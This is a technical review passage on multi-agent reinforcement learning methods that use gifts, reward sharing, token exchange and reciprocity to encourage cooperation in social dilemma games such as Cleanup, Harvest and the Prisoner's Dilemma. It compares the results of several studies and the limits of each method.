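Dong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, analyzed second-order free riding in a one-step public goods game with ten players. Players could contribute, defect or stay out for a fixed reward. They could also contribute and pay $k=0.35$ to impose a fine of 2 on a defector. The game uses fines rather than gifts, but the problem is the same because all contributors benefit from a fine and only one pays for it.

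Policy-gradient learners raise the probability of an action in proportion to how much it improves their expected reward. Dong and colleagues compared this pressure for contributing with fines and for contributing without them. The difference is

$$-k\sum_{j\neq i}\theta^{j,D}$$

where $\theta^{j,D}$ is the probability that player $j$ defects. It is negative whenever anyone might defect, however large the fine, so learners drift from fining to merely contributing. Once nobody fines defectors, defection spreads, and then players start staying out. The population ended without cooperation from every starting point. When the players who fined defectors also fined contributors who didn't, some starting points led to stable cooperation.

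A similar pattern appeared in Cleanup, where an agent that rewarded or punished another lost a tenth of the incentive's value. Although this loss was small, not all agents gave rewards. Between about 2 and 3.3 million training steps, some learned to reward the cleaners while others ate the apples and left the rewarding to them, and the group's return rose and fell.

The remedy was an extra training term that pushes agents with similar behaviour in the game to give similar incentives. If other harvesters reward cleaners, an agent that harvests learns to reward them too. The group settled into three harvesters who rewarded two cleaners. Without the term, rewards to cleaners kept rising and falling. But a designer has to impose this term, and a self-interested agent would do better without it.

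### Gifting in Harvest

Lupu and Precup tested their three rules in Perolat and colleagues' version of Harvest, with ten agents and the same tagging beam, which temporarily removes its target from the game. They added a gifting beam with the same range, which split a gift of 1 equally among all the agents it reached. The fixed budget was 40 per episode, and the replenishable budget grew by 1 for every two apples an agent collected. Agents looked identical to one another.

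Without gifting, the agents had the collapse that Perolat and colleagues described, and recovered by tagging each other. The collapse lasted from about episode 1,500 to episode 3,500, and it was just as deep and long under either budget rule. Agents with zero-sum gifts had only a small dip. They settled at around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the other groups, but all the groups ended up at about the same level. Each curve is an average of only four training configurations.

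Gifting rates fell towards zero under all three rules, so they don't support the conclusion that generosity saved the apples. Agents with budgets still used the gifting action now and then, but only as a way of waiting after their budgets had run out.

Much of the benefit seems to have come from the tagging beam. The agents explored by acting at random, so early in training they often gave by accident. Under the zero-sum rule, an agent that gave by accident lost 1 reward if another agent was in range and nothing if the space was empty. Lupu and Precup suggest that agents therefore learned to tag whoever stood in front of them, which removed the recipient, and so could already aim by the time apples became scarce. For most of the period in which the other groups were collapsing, they fired about a quarter as often as agents without gifting, yet kept more of their rivals out of play.

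The researchers then disabled both beams for the trained agents. Every group became greedy and stripped the map, and none recovered. In the full game, keeping the apples growing had depended on agents removing one another, so no group had learned lasting restraint.

One difference remained in this test. Between episodes 1,500 and 3,000, agents trained with zero-sum gifts became greedy more slowly and sometimes left isolated apples alone. Lupu and Precup believe that the agents had used gifts during training to encourage restraint. That is possible, but the gifting beam was poorly suited to this because it rewarded everyone in range, including an agent that had just eaten the last apple in a patch. Early tagging could also explain the difference, because agents with fewer rivals had less reason to grab an apple before another agent did.

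The study had no control group in which agents could take an action that lowered their own reward by 1 when someone was in range but gave nobody anything. Such a group could have distinguished between these explanations. The study shows that adding a gift action that lowers the giver's own reward can speed up learning in a game where tagging solves the problem, but not that the agents became generous or that gifts rewarded anyone for holding back.

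Lupu and Precup cite two conditions from biology for lasting mutual giving. Agents need many chances to return a favour, and a way to recognise others that never return one. Their agents had only the first.

### Later tests

Later tests of gifting have mostly been disappointing. In *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2024) ran the zero-sum and replenishable rules 20 times per game. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents under both rules ended in mutual defection, which earned less than random play. In Harvest with six agents, they did no better than agents without gifts. With twelve agents they did slightly better, but their returns gradually declined as they tagged each other more. These agents used a different learning algorithm from Lupu and Precup's agents and played much shorter episodes. The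 results therefore don't rule out the earlier benefit, but they suggest it depends on the set-up.

Kölle, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication*, repeated the test with agents that used a simulated quantum circuit in place of a neural network. Each agent decided separately whether to send a gift of 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents under the zero-sum rule soon stopped giving and defected, while agents with a fixed budget of 10 cooperated for brief spells. In a repeated game of Chicken, one agent under the zero-sum rule ended up exploiting the other almost completely.

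The size of the gift may be part of the problem. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers often set incentives at 1 without analysing whether that is enough. In its example of a Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gets exactly 1 less by cooperating than by defecting, whatever its partner does, so a gift of 1 in return for cooperating would only make up the loss. If all the payoffs were ten times larger, the same gift would make up only a tenth of the loss.

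### Gifting in stag hunts

Gifting has done better in games where cooperation is stable once the agents reach it. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, studied it in the Stag Hunt that Peysakhovich and Lerer used, where hunting together gives each agent a reward of 2 and foraging gives 1. They set the reward for hunting alone to −2, −6 or −10, which they call low, medium and high risk. A selfish agent then does better by hunting only if the probability that its partner hunts is above 3/4, 7/8 or 11/12, respectively.

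They used zero-sum gifts. If player $i$ gives $g_i$ and the others' gifts are spread evenly, its payoff changes by

$$-g_i+\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}g_j$$

The player controls only the first term, so not giving leaves it better off by $g_i$ whatever the others do. Wang and colleagues use this to prove that, in a game played once, nobody gives in any Nash equilibrium where players choose without randomising. They also prove that adding the gift action neither creates nor removes such equilibria. Gifts can therefore affect only which of the existing equilibria the agents reach.

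The researchers treated learning as a dynamical system, a set of equations that describe how the agents' policies change from any starting point. Each agent had four actions (hunting or foraging, with or without a gift) and a number for each action that set how likely the agent was to choose it. All eight numbers followed the exact gradient of expected reward. The researchers then checked which starting points led to joint hunting, a set called its basin of attraction. Gifting enlarged this basin at all three levels of risk, and larger gifts enlarged it more.

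Wang and colleagues attribute this to gifts reducing the recipient's risk, but their equations suggest that the cause in this model is the reward the giver loses. A gift reaches the partner whether the partner hunts or forages, so it adds the same amount to both options and doesn't affect how the partner's policy changes.

An example shows how. Take the medium-risk game with a gift of 10, and two agents with the same policy:

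| Action | Probability | Expected payoff, without gifts received | Difference from the agent's average | Update (probability × difference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 0.4 | −1.2 | +3.12 | +1.25 |
| Forage | 0.2 | 1.0 | +5.32 | +1.06 |
| Hunt and give | 0.2 | −11.2 | −6.88 | −1.38 |
| Forage and give | 0.2 | −9.0 | −4.68 | −0.94 |

Giving loses the agent so much reward that both actions without a gift earn more than its average. Hunting gets the larger update because the agent already does it twice as often, even though foraging earns 2.2 more. Without gift actions, an agent that hunted twice as often as it foraged would move towards foraging. If the updates raise the probability of hunting above 7/8 before the agents stop giving, the pair goes on to hunt together. The same effect strengthens foraging in agents that already prefer it, but most of those would have ended up foraging anyway.

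The researchers also trained agents with deep Q-networks, which learn from sampled rewards instead of exact gradients. They used a gift of 10 and ran each condition 1,024 times from random starting points:

| Game | Reached the best equilibrium without gifting | With gifting |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt, high risk | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Stag Hunt, medium risk | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| Stag Hunt, low risk | 25.4% | 22.0% |
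| Three players, medium risk | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| Four players, medium risk | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| Ten rounds, medium risk | 0.0% | 19.7% |
| Assurance (a lone hunter gets 0) | 56.8% | 63.3% |

Gifting helped most when hunting was riskiest, though about four in five of those runs still ended in foraging. The benefit shrank as players were added. At low risk, gifting slightly lowered the success rate. The extra actions may make exploration harder, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. Gifts also had to be larger when the risk was higher. This may be why agents under the zero-sum rule did not learn to hunt when Kölle and colleagues tested gifts of 1 in a low-risk Stag Hunt.

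Agents that learn from samples could also respond to the gifts they receive. If an agent happens to receive a gift of 10 while hunting, it will overrate hunting for a while. We can't tell from the success rates how much this contributed. In the ten-round game, each agent sees what the other did in the previous round, so gifts can also become part of a lasting strategy. Wang and colleagues did only preliminary work on that case.

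### Why a dilemma is harder to remove

In the Stag Hunt, an agent that leaves a joint hunt to forage loses 1, so gifts, or the reward lost by giving them, have to influence the agents only until both are hunting. The gifts can then stop without harm. In the pot game, a player can always gain 0.4 by withdrawing its contribution, even when everyone else contributes. Gifts would therefore have to continue for as long as the contributions do, and every giver would gain by stopping. Zero-sum gifts add no equilibria to a game played once, so the only equilibrium of the pot game is still for nobody to contribute.

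An outside payer can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. In an example from *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the payer does this by giving each player 1 unit if both cooperate. Learners may still settle on joint defection in a Stag Hunt, so the payer also promises 2 units to any player who cooperates alone. Once both cooperate, the payer never has to pay those 2 units, but it has to keep paying each player 1 unit.

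Players can also change the game themselves by committing to payments in advance. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024), each player sets a fixed rule for what its agent will pay after each outcome, and the agents then learn under those rules. In the paper's Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection gives each player 1/3. If player 1 promises to pay slightly more than 1/3 whenever player 2's agent cooperates, that agent learns to cooperate. Player 1's agent still defects, so player 1 ends with almost 5/3, while player 2 gets barely more than before.

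Unlike gifts, these payments depend on what the other agent did, and the paying agent cannot learn to stop making them. Kolumbus and colleagues prove that in two-player games, equilibrium payments never leave either player worse off than no payments. Two-player games also have no third player who could pay instead. In the pot game, a player could commit to paying 0.41 for a co-player's contribution and gain 0.19, but the three players who had promised nothing would each gain 0.6, so each player would still do better to wait for another to commit.

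## How can an agent learn which gifts pay off?

In the payment games of Kolumbus and colleagues, players fix their payment rules before their agents start learning. An agent that learns such a rule itself must connect each gift with its delayed effect on the recipient, which ordinary reinforcement learning fails to do.

Yang and colleagues addressed this in 2020 with a method called Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO). The giver works out how a gift changes the recipient's next policy update, and how that change affects the giver's own reward.

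### Learning through the recipient's update

An LIO agent separately learns an ordinary policy, which chooses its actions, and an incentive function, which chooses its gifts to other agents. The incentive function is a neural network that takes the agent's own observation and the other agents' current actions, and outputs a gift for each of those agents. Gifts range from zero to a fixed ceiling, which Yang and colleagues set high enough to exceed what an agent loses by cooperating.

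Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode, and each receives its extrinsic reward plus any gifts.
2. Each agent updates its policy to earn more of that combined reward.
3. The agents play a second episode with their new policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function to raise its own extrinsic return in the second episode, minus a charge for the gifts it gave in the first.

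For agent $i$, the quantity to maximise in the last step is

$$J^i-\kappa\sum_t\gamma^t\sum_{j\neq i}g^{ij}_t$$

where $J^i$ is its expected extrinsic return in the second episode, $g^{ij}_t$ is its gift to agent $j$ at step $t$ of the first, and $\kappa$ sets the size of the charge. If $\phi^i$ stands for the settings of the incentive function and $\hat\theta^j$ for those of agent $j$'s updated policy, the gradient of $J^i$ is

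$$\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{\partial\hat\theta^j}{\partial\phi^i}\,\frac{\partial J^i}{\partial\hat\theta^j}$$

Gifts change the recipient's policy, and the new policy affects the giver's return. The giver can calculate the first effect from the formula by which gifts enter the recipient's update, so it needs to know or estimate how the other agents learn.

### A lever and a door

In the two-player Escape Room, one agent can leave through a door and get a reward of 10, but only if the other pulls a lever and loses 1. An agent also loses 1 if it moves anywhere while nobody pulls the lever, and loses nothing if it stays put. The highest combined reward is 9, but an agent that considers only its own reward has no reason to pull the lever.

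A simplified version shows how the giver learns. Suppose it always heads for the door and pays $g$ for a pull, while its partner pulls with probability $p$ and otherwise stays put. The partner's expected reward is $p(g-1)$, so an update with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$\hat p=p+\eta(g-1)$$

The giver gets 10 if the partner pulls and −1 if it doesn't, so its expected reward is now $11\hat p-1$. Each extra unit of gift raises this expected reward by $11\eta$.

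If $p=0.10$ and $\eta=0.01$, the probability of a pull falls to 0.090 with no gift. With a gift of 0.5 it falls only to 0.095, which makes the giver's expected return 0.055 higher than with no gift. The partner is still learning to stay put, but the giver already has a reason to give more. Once the gift exceeds 1, the partner starts learning to pull.

In 20 training runs, LIO agents came close to the best possible total, which is 9 with two players and 8 with three, where two must pull the lever. Ordinary learners either stayed where they were or went for the door, and their totals were negative. Yang and colleagues also tested a version in which each agent estimated the others' policies from their actions. This version also solved both games, but more slowly.

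The recipient didn't always benefit. In one variant, an LIO agent could use only the door and an ordinary learner could use only the lever. The pair's total again came close to 9, but the lever-puller's average reward stayed between −1 and 0 even with gifts included, so the gifts only partly offset its penalty for pulling the lever. It would have received 0 by never moving. Yang and colleagues explain that the gift doesn't have to stay above 1, because once the recipient is in the habit of pulling the lever and explores less, it seldom tries staying put.

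### When only one agent gives

In the paper's Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2, whatever the partner does.

Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents end up cooperating in this game. A recipient becomes more likely to cooperate when the gift for cooperating exceeds the gift for defecting by more than 1. The giver gains 2 whenever its partner switches to cooperation, so each update raises the gift for cooperating and lowers the gift for defecting until the gap exceeds 1. The proof leaves out the charge for giving. In training, pairs reached a combined reward near −2, the best possible.

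When the researchers paired an LIO agent with an ordinary learner, the ordinary learner cooperated and the LIO agent defected, for a combined reward near −3. The LIO agent had learned to reward cooperation, but its partner gave it no reward for cooperating, and defecting earned it 1 more. With a gift just above 1, the ordinary learner would end just above −2, barely better off than if both had defected. Two LIO agents cooperate because each rewards the other for doing so, not because either has learned to value their combined reward.

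### Cleaners and harvesters

In Cleanup, Yang and colleagues trained pairs of agents on small maps that each agent could see in full. They removed fining and made every agent face the same way, so that it had to walk to the river to clean. One LIO agent became a cleaner, while the other ate nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Over five runs, the LIO pairs collected almost as much as a pair under central control, and more than selfish or guilt-averse pairs. The selfish agents also learned to clean here, but then competed for the apples. LIO's advantage therefore probably came more from dividing the work than from getting agents to clean.

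To find out which actions the harvester rewarded, the researchers tested it during training with three scripted partners. One cleaned successfully, one fired the cleaning beam but missed the waste, and one only moved around in the river. At several points in the first 35,000 episodes, the harvester gave much more reward for successful cleaning than for misses. After 40,000 episodes it rewarded misses too. Its regular partner rarely missed by then, so the network had probably lost the ability to distinguish misses from successful cleaning.

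Dong and colleagues found that LIO learned to cooperate in Cleanup with three agents but did less well with more. Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2020) point out in *D3C* that each LIO agent needs access to every other agent's policy, incentive function and return, which is one difficulty with larger groups.

### Who pays for the gifts?

An LIO agent learns its policy from its extrinsic reward plus the gifts it receives, with nothing deducted for the gifts it gives. Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, object that the lack of a deduction changes the original game. Gemp and colleagues also object that the source of the extra reward isn't explained.

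Yang and colleagues kept the cost of gifts out of the policy's reward because the policy doesn't choose the gifts, and penalising it for them would distort what it learns about its own actions. They applied the cost to the incentive function, which does choose them. This reasoning doesn't determine how large the cost should be. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, the cost per unit given, $\kappa$, was 0. In Cleanup it was 0.0001, so a gift of 2 counted as a loss of 0.0002 apples.

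LIO agents would usually give nothing if they were charged the full amount of their gifts, because the calculation weighs the full charge against the benefit of a single policy update. In the pot game, suppose a co-player contributes half the time and learns at a rate of 0.01. Raising the gift for contributing by 1 unit makes the co-player 0.01 more likely to contribute after one update. Each contribution is worth 0.6 to the giver, so the expected benefit is 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006. The expected charge is $0.5\kappa$, so the giver learns to give only if $\kappa$ is below 0.012. Yet if the giver actually gave up 0.45 for each contribution, it would still be 0.15 better off each time.

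Yang and colleagues found that results were sensitive to the size of this charge. A large charge drove gifts to zero before either side had learned the effects of giving, and they suggest that having no charge could lead to wasteful giving. A small charge also hides second-order free riding, since an agent gains little by leaving the giving to others when its own gifts barely reduce its reward. The experiments show that LIO agents can learn which behaviour is worth rewarding, but not that they would keep rewarding it if the gifts came out of their own earnings.

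### Learning what share to pass on

Two other methods keep the total reward fixed. They resemble reward exchange, except that the agents learn how much to share, and with whom.

*Learning to Share in Multi-Agent RL* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives each agent two policies. At every step, a high-level policy sets the fraction of reward the agent keeps and the fraction it passes to each neighbour. A low-level policy chooses actions to maximise the agent's reward after sharing. The two policies learn alternately, and the high-level policy is trained to maximise the group's total reward.

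The researchers tested this method, called LToS, in two larger games. In Jungle, 20 agents look for food, which gives a reward of 1. An agent that attacks another gains 2, and the victim loses 4. In Traffic, each agent controls the lights at one of 36 intersections. The score is the average number of red lights a vehicle waits for at each intersection, so lower is better.

| Method | Jungle: average reward per step | Traffic: red lights per intersection |
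|---|---|---|
| Learned shares (LToS) | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Fixed shares | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Same learner, no sharing | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| LIO | 0.00 | 7.74 |
| Estimated best possible | 0.95 | 0.50 |

Most intersections kept less of their own reward at rush hour, when a queue at one affects its neighbours most. Fixed shares can't adjust like this. Yi and colleagues attribute LIO's failure in Jungle to the fact that agents' neighbours keep changing and the agents can't tell them apart. LToS has one advantage in the comparison, though, because its high-level policies work for the group from the start, while an LIO agent gives only if it expects to gain. The LToS results show what well-chosen sharing can achieve, but not that self-interested agents would choose to share this way.

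In D3C, agents learn how to share their rewards by trial and error. Each starts by keeping 99% of its reward. It then makes a small random change to its shares and keeps the new shares for a random number of training steps, so that the policies have time to respond. If its return falls during the trial, it moves its shares in the opposite direction. Otherwise, it leaves them as they are. Gemp and colleagues derived this rule from the price of anarchy, which compares the total loss in a game's worst equilibrium with the lowest total loss possible.

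In five-agent Cleanup, D3C agents did better than selfish ones, both in total and individually. They took turns cleaning and eating, and all ended with a positive return. Agents trained on the team reward always split into three that ate and two that cleaned and earned nothing themselves. In Coins, D3C agents came close to the best total but sometimes went back to taking each other's coins for a while before cooperating again.

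### Copying similar agents

Learning what a gift is worth doesn't stop second-order free riding. To discourage it, Dong and colleagues added a training term that penalises an agent for giving different incentives from the others in its group. This depends on knowing which agents behave alike, so their method groups agents by their effect on the shared resource, for example by how much waste they clean.

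In their one-step public goods game with fines, this adds a second pressure to the one that makes contributors stop fining. The new pressure favours whatever most contributors already do, so it can sustain fining once fining is common, but it discourages fining when most contributors don't fine.

In Cleanup and Harvest, the method needed about 5 million training steps to reach stable cooperation. Without the penalty, it did worse than every baseline, including LIO, in Cleanup with five and ten agents. When the giving part of each agent learned from rewards that included gifts received, agents learned to give heavily to one another whatever anyone did, and the gifts outweighed the extrinsic rewards from the game. In the final design, this part learns only from extrinsic reward and the cost of giving.

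### When rewards change scale

Token exchange shows exactly when a gift of fixed size stops working as the game's rewards grow. In Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange (MATE), agents don't learn what to give but follow a protocol, which Kölle and colleagues describe in two phases:

1. An agent that is doing at least as well as its recent average sends a token worth $x$ to each neighbour.
2. A neighbour adds the token to its own reward. If it is then doing at least as well as usual, it sends $x$ back. If not, it sends back $-x$.

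Two cooperators each gain $2x$, one token as a request and one as a reply. A defector that exploits a cooperator sends it $x$ and gets $-x$ in return. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, let $R$ be the payoff when both cooperate, $P$ when both defect, $T$ for a lone defector and $S$ for the cooperator it exploits. Cooperating with a cooperator pays at least as well as defecting if $R+2x\ge T-x$. Cooperating with a defector does if $S+x\ge P$. Altmann and colleagues combine the two conditions into

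$$x\ge\max\left\{P-S,\ \frac{T-R}{3}\right\}$$

In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Yang and colleagues used, $x$ must be at least 1. If all the payoffs were ten times larger, $x$ would have to be at least 10. LIO has a similar limit because its gifts are capped. With a cap of 3, no gift could make up for a loss of 10.

Rescaling rewards during training doesn't solve this. Many learning algorithms normalise returns so that a change of scale doesn't disturb learning, but Altmann and colleagues explain that this leaves the ratio between incentives and game rewards unchanged, and that ratio determines whether agents benefit from cooperating. *MEDIATE* (2024) also identifies the preset token as a central limitation of MATE. In *Social Influence-Based Mutual Acknowledgement Token Exchange (Student Abstract)*, Mizuno, Namikoshi and Sakurai propose an adaptive token.

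In 2026, Altmann and colleagues replaced MATE's token with a difference in rewards in a method called DRIVE (Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange). An agent that does at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported one. The first agent adds the lowest reply to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts the lowest reply it sent. If a defector has 0 and its partner averages −3, the reply is −3, so the two swap rewards and the defector ends with −3 and the partner with 0.

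These are one player's payoffs in the same Prisoner's Dilemma, with a MATE token of 1:

| Payoffs | Both cooperate | Cooperates alone | Defects alone | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | −1 | −3 | 0 | −2 |
| With MATE | 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| With DRIVE | −1 | 0 | −3 | −2 |
| Original × 10 | −10 | −30 | 0 | −20 |
| × 10, with MATE | −8 | −29 | −1 | −20 |
| × 10, with DRIVE | −10 | 0 | −30 | −20 |

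After the payoffs grow tenfold, a player using MATE does better by defecting, whatever its partner does. A player using DRIVE still does better by cooperating, because the differences grow tenfold too.

DRIVE also makes contributing the better choice in the pot game, if average rewards have settled. Before DRIVE changes the rewards, a lone free rider has 3.4 and each of the four contributors has 2.4. The free rider then receives replies of −1 and drops to 2.4, less than the 3.0 it would have had by contributing. Each contributor subtracts −1, which raises its reward to 3.4, so the group's total goes from 13 to 16. With more than two agents, DRIVE, like LIO, creates new reward rather than transferring it from one agent to another.

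In experiments with steady rewards, DRIVE and MATE both did well. Altmann and colleagues then changed the rewards during training in four ways, using a steady rise, a decay towards zero, a rise in steps, and irregular swings that died away. They ran each method 20 times per condition. The first three changes hardly affected DRIVE, and under the fourth its performance dipped briefly whenever rewards came close to zero. MATE continued to do well only in Harvest with steadily rising rewards, and elsewhere it sometimes did worse than agents with no incentives. LIO still worked in four-agent Coins but got worse in the other games.

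DRIVE depends on agents reporting their rewards honestly, and a defector has a reason not to report. If it never does, its partner has nothing to reply to, so the defector keeps its reward of 0 while the partner stays at −3. Altmann and colleagues argue that silent agents also miss out on the benefits of the exchange, but in this game the reply to a defector's report can only lower the defector's reward.

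The method also assumes that a change in scale affects every agent alike. If a faulty sensor doubled just one agent's apple rewards, the exchange would cut that agent's reward as if it had been free riding.

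## What protects an agent that gives from being exploited?

An altruistic agent among selfish ones can end up doing all the work. In 2024, Kong and colleagues tested this in a four-agent version of Cleanup where agents had to walk to each piece of waste to remove it. Three of the agents learned only from their own rewards, and the fourth learned from the group's total. After 30,000 episodes, the fourth agent did all the cleaning and earned nothing, while the other three ate apples. Four selfish learners earn almost nothing in this game, so the altruist's cleaning made nearly all of the group's reward possible. Its training still worked as intended, because the group's total was high.

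The same thing happens in simpler games. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) paired a selfish learner with an agent trained to cooperate unconditionally. In one of their games, the Traveler's Dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. Both get the lower number, but the player who named it gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less.

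| Repeated game | Unconditional cooperator | Selfish partner | Each player, if both cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.7 | 3.7 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | 2.9 | 3.8 | 4 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 4.9 | 8.5 | 10 |

The cooperator earned less than its partner in all three games. The Prisoner's Dilemma was the only game in which the selfish partner earned more than it would have through mutual cooperation.

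An agent can protect itself by making its help depend on what the others do or on an agreement that they cannot leave unilaterally.

### Gifts that depend on being helped

Kong and colleagues designed a method called LASE (Learning to balance Altruism and Self-interest based on Empathy). At each step, a LASE agent gives part of its reward to its co-players in zero-sum gifts. Each co-player's share depends on how much its latest action helped the giver.

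To estimate this, the giver compares two values. One is the reward it expects to earn from now on, given what everyone has just done. The other is what it would expect on average if that one co-player had acted as the giver predicted, with everyone else's actions unchanged. The fraction of agent $i$'s reward that goes to agent $j$ is

$$w^{ij}=\frac{Q^i(\mathbf a)-\sum_{a'}\hat\pi^j(a')\,Q^i(\mathbf a^{-j},a')}{(N-1)\,(Q^i_{\max}-Q^i_{\min})}$$

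Here $Q^i(\mathbf a)$ is agent $i$'s estimate of its own future extrinsic reward after the joint action $\mathbf a$, and $\hat\pi^j(a')$ is the probability agent $i$ assigned to agent $j$ choosing action $a'$. $Q^i_{\max}$ and $Q^i_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest values agent $j$ could have brought about. If the result is negative, the gift is zero. No co-player can get more than $1/(N-1)$ of the giver's reward.

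In the pot game, a co-player's contribution is worth 0.6 to the giver. If the giver expected it with probability $p$, the fraction is

$$\frac{0.6-0.6p}{4\times 0.6}=\frac{1-p}{4}$$

Suppose four LASE agents contribute and the fifth player is a selfish learner. If the learner also contributes, each LASE agent has 3 units and gives the learner $0.75(1-p)$, for a total of $3(1-p)$. When $p$ is below about 0.87, these gifts exceed the 0.4 the learner loses by contributing. If the learner keeps its unit, it gets no gifts.

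A LASE agent's gifts shrink as the recipient's contribution becomes more predictable, and an agent that always contributes eventually receives no gifts for doing so. This may be why pairs of LASE agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma settled on a cooperation probability of about 0.93 rather than 1.

A LASE agent needs to observe its co-players' actions, but not their rewards. It also has to predict what they will do while seeing only its own part of the map. When Kong and colleagues removed the prediction network and treated every action as equally likely, the agents gave away more (46% of their reward in Cleanup, compared with 35%) and performed slightly worse.

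### LASE in Cleanup

The researchers describe one run with four LASE agents in detail, because a different agent may do the cleaning in each run. One agent did all the cleaning and picked no apples. The other three gave it more than they gave one another, which narrowed the gap between its reward and theirs.

LASE had an equality score of 0.802, compared with 0.496 for four agents trained on the group's total. If one agent in four earns nothing, the score cannot exceed 0.75, so in a run like this one a score of 0.802 must include the gifts. The group-trained agents' score is close to the 0.5 that results when two agents share everything equally and two get nothing, and in the run shown for them, only two of the four earned anything. But equality alone is a poor guide, because selfish learners scored 0.824 while earning almost nothing.

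Agents trained on the group's total reward still earned more than LASE agents in Cleanup, in Coins and in a game where an agent loses 4 by clearing a snowdrift and everyone gains 6. They had access to everyone's rewards, which LASE agents did not. In a larger Cleanup with eight agents, LASE groups earned a total of 56.5, compared with 20.8 for inequity aversion and 1.3 for LIO.

Two further tests put a single LASE agent among other kinds of agents. In one, where its co-players followed fixed scripts, it gave the largest share of its reward to an agent that always cleaned, less to one that acted at random, and the least to one that always went for apples.

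In the other, a LASE agent took the altruist's place among the three selfish learners. Its gifts led one of them to clean, while the LASE agent and the other two ate apples. The group earned about as much as it had with the altruist, but the LASE agent now shared in the reward. Only the LASE agent gave the cleaner anything, though the two selfish learners in the orchard also benefited from the cleaning.

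LASE limits what an agent can lose to free riders by no longer giving to those that don't help, but it cannot make them help. If no co-player responds to the gifts, the river stays dirty unless the LASE agent cleans it.

### Answering defection with defection

Agents can reciprocate without gifts by rewarding and punishing one another through ordinary moves in the game. The best-known example is tit-for-tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move.

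Suppose five players repeat the pot game, each round is followed by another with probability $\delta$, and four of the players copy what the fifth did in the previous round. The fifth player gets 3 per round if it always contributes. If it stops, it gets 3.4 once and 1 in each later round, so contributing is better when $\delta$ is above 1/6.

If only one player copies it and the other three always contribute, stopping yields 3.4 once and 2.8 afterwards. Contributing is then better only when $\delta$ is above 2/3, so reciprocity is a weaker deterrent in a group. It also hurts bystanders, because when the copying player withdraws its unit, each of the three who always contribute loses 0.6 per round.

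Cleanup has no single move to copy. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained "imitators" to match how much another agent helps them, instead of its exact moves. An imitator learns to estimate how much each action of a selfish "innovator" raises or lowers the imitator's own future reward. It adds up these effects, with older ones counting less, to get a niceness score $N$. It then applies the same estimates to its own actions and receives an intrinsic reward of

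$$-\left(N_{\text{imitator}}-N_{\text{innovator}}\right)^2$$

The penalty is zero when the two scores match. If the innovator stops helping, the imitators stop too, and the innovator's return falls.

Groups of one innovator and four imitators did much better in Cleanup and Harvest than groups of five selfish agents. In Cleanup, the innovator periodically went to the river, and several imitators joined it. Training imitators only to copy the innovator's policy worked no better than selfish training, because those imitators did not respond to what the innovator did within an episode. When the researchers continued training a group made up only of copies of a trained innovator, contributions soon fell.

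Imitators have to observe the innovator's situation and actions. The method also assumes an action has the same effect whichever agent takes it, so it does not suit games where agents have different roles or payoffs. Four of the five agents in these groups were imitators, so the results don't show how well one imitator would do among four selfish agents.

Alamiyan-Harandi, Hassanjani and Ramazi (2023), in *Kindness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, added a measure of intention to inequity aversion. They multiply each comparison in the penalty by the co-player's "intention", which is how much its action changed the surroundings divided by the largest change that any of its alternatives would have caused. An agent that earns more than a co-player therefore gets a larger penalty if that co-player's action had a large effect.

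| Agents learn from | Cleanup, 5 agents | Harvest, 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 471 | 622 |
| Inequity aversion | 402 | 495 |
| Kindness reward | 757 | 679 |

(The paper describes these agents as averse to earning more than others, but the weights it lists would penalise earning less under its own formula.)

The kindness reward may not protect an agent from exploitation. It needs access to every agent's actions and rewards, and it measures intention by the size of a change, regardless of whether the change helped. In principle, an agent that strips an apple patch could score as highly as one that cleans the river. The researchers also did not test the reward against selfish partners, which exploited the guilt-averse agents of 2018.

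### Learning to reciprocate with a selfish partner

Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) ran such tests in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*. Their agents, called Reciprocators, keep a balance of favours with each partner. The balance rises when the partner's action increases the Reciprocator's expected return and falls when the Reciprocator does the same for the partner. At each step, the Reciprocator gets an intrinsic reward equal to the current balance times the effect of its own action on the partner. It is therefore rewarded for helping the partner when the balance is positive and for harming the partner when the balance is negative.

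In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two selfish learners averaged −1.98 each. When a selfish learner played a Reciprocator, it averaged −1.06 and the Reciprocator −1.03. Zhou and colleagues also tested Model-Free Opponent Shaping, a more powerful method that practises against many learning opponents to learn how to steer them. It averaged −0.65 against a selfish learner, which got −1.88, and −0.98 against a Reciprocator, which got −1.06. It therefore outscored the Reciprocator by 0.08, compared with 1.23 for the selfish learner.

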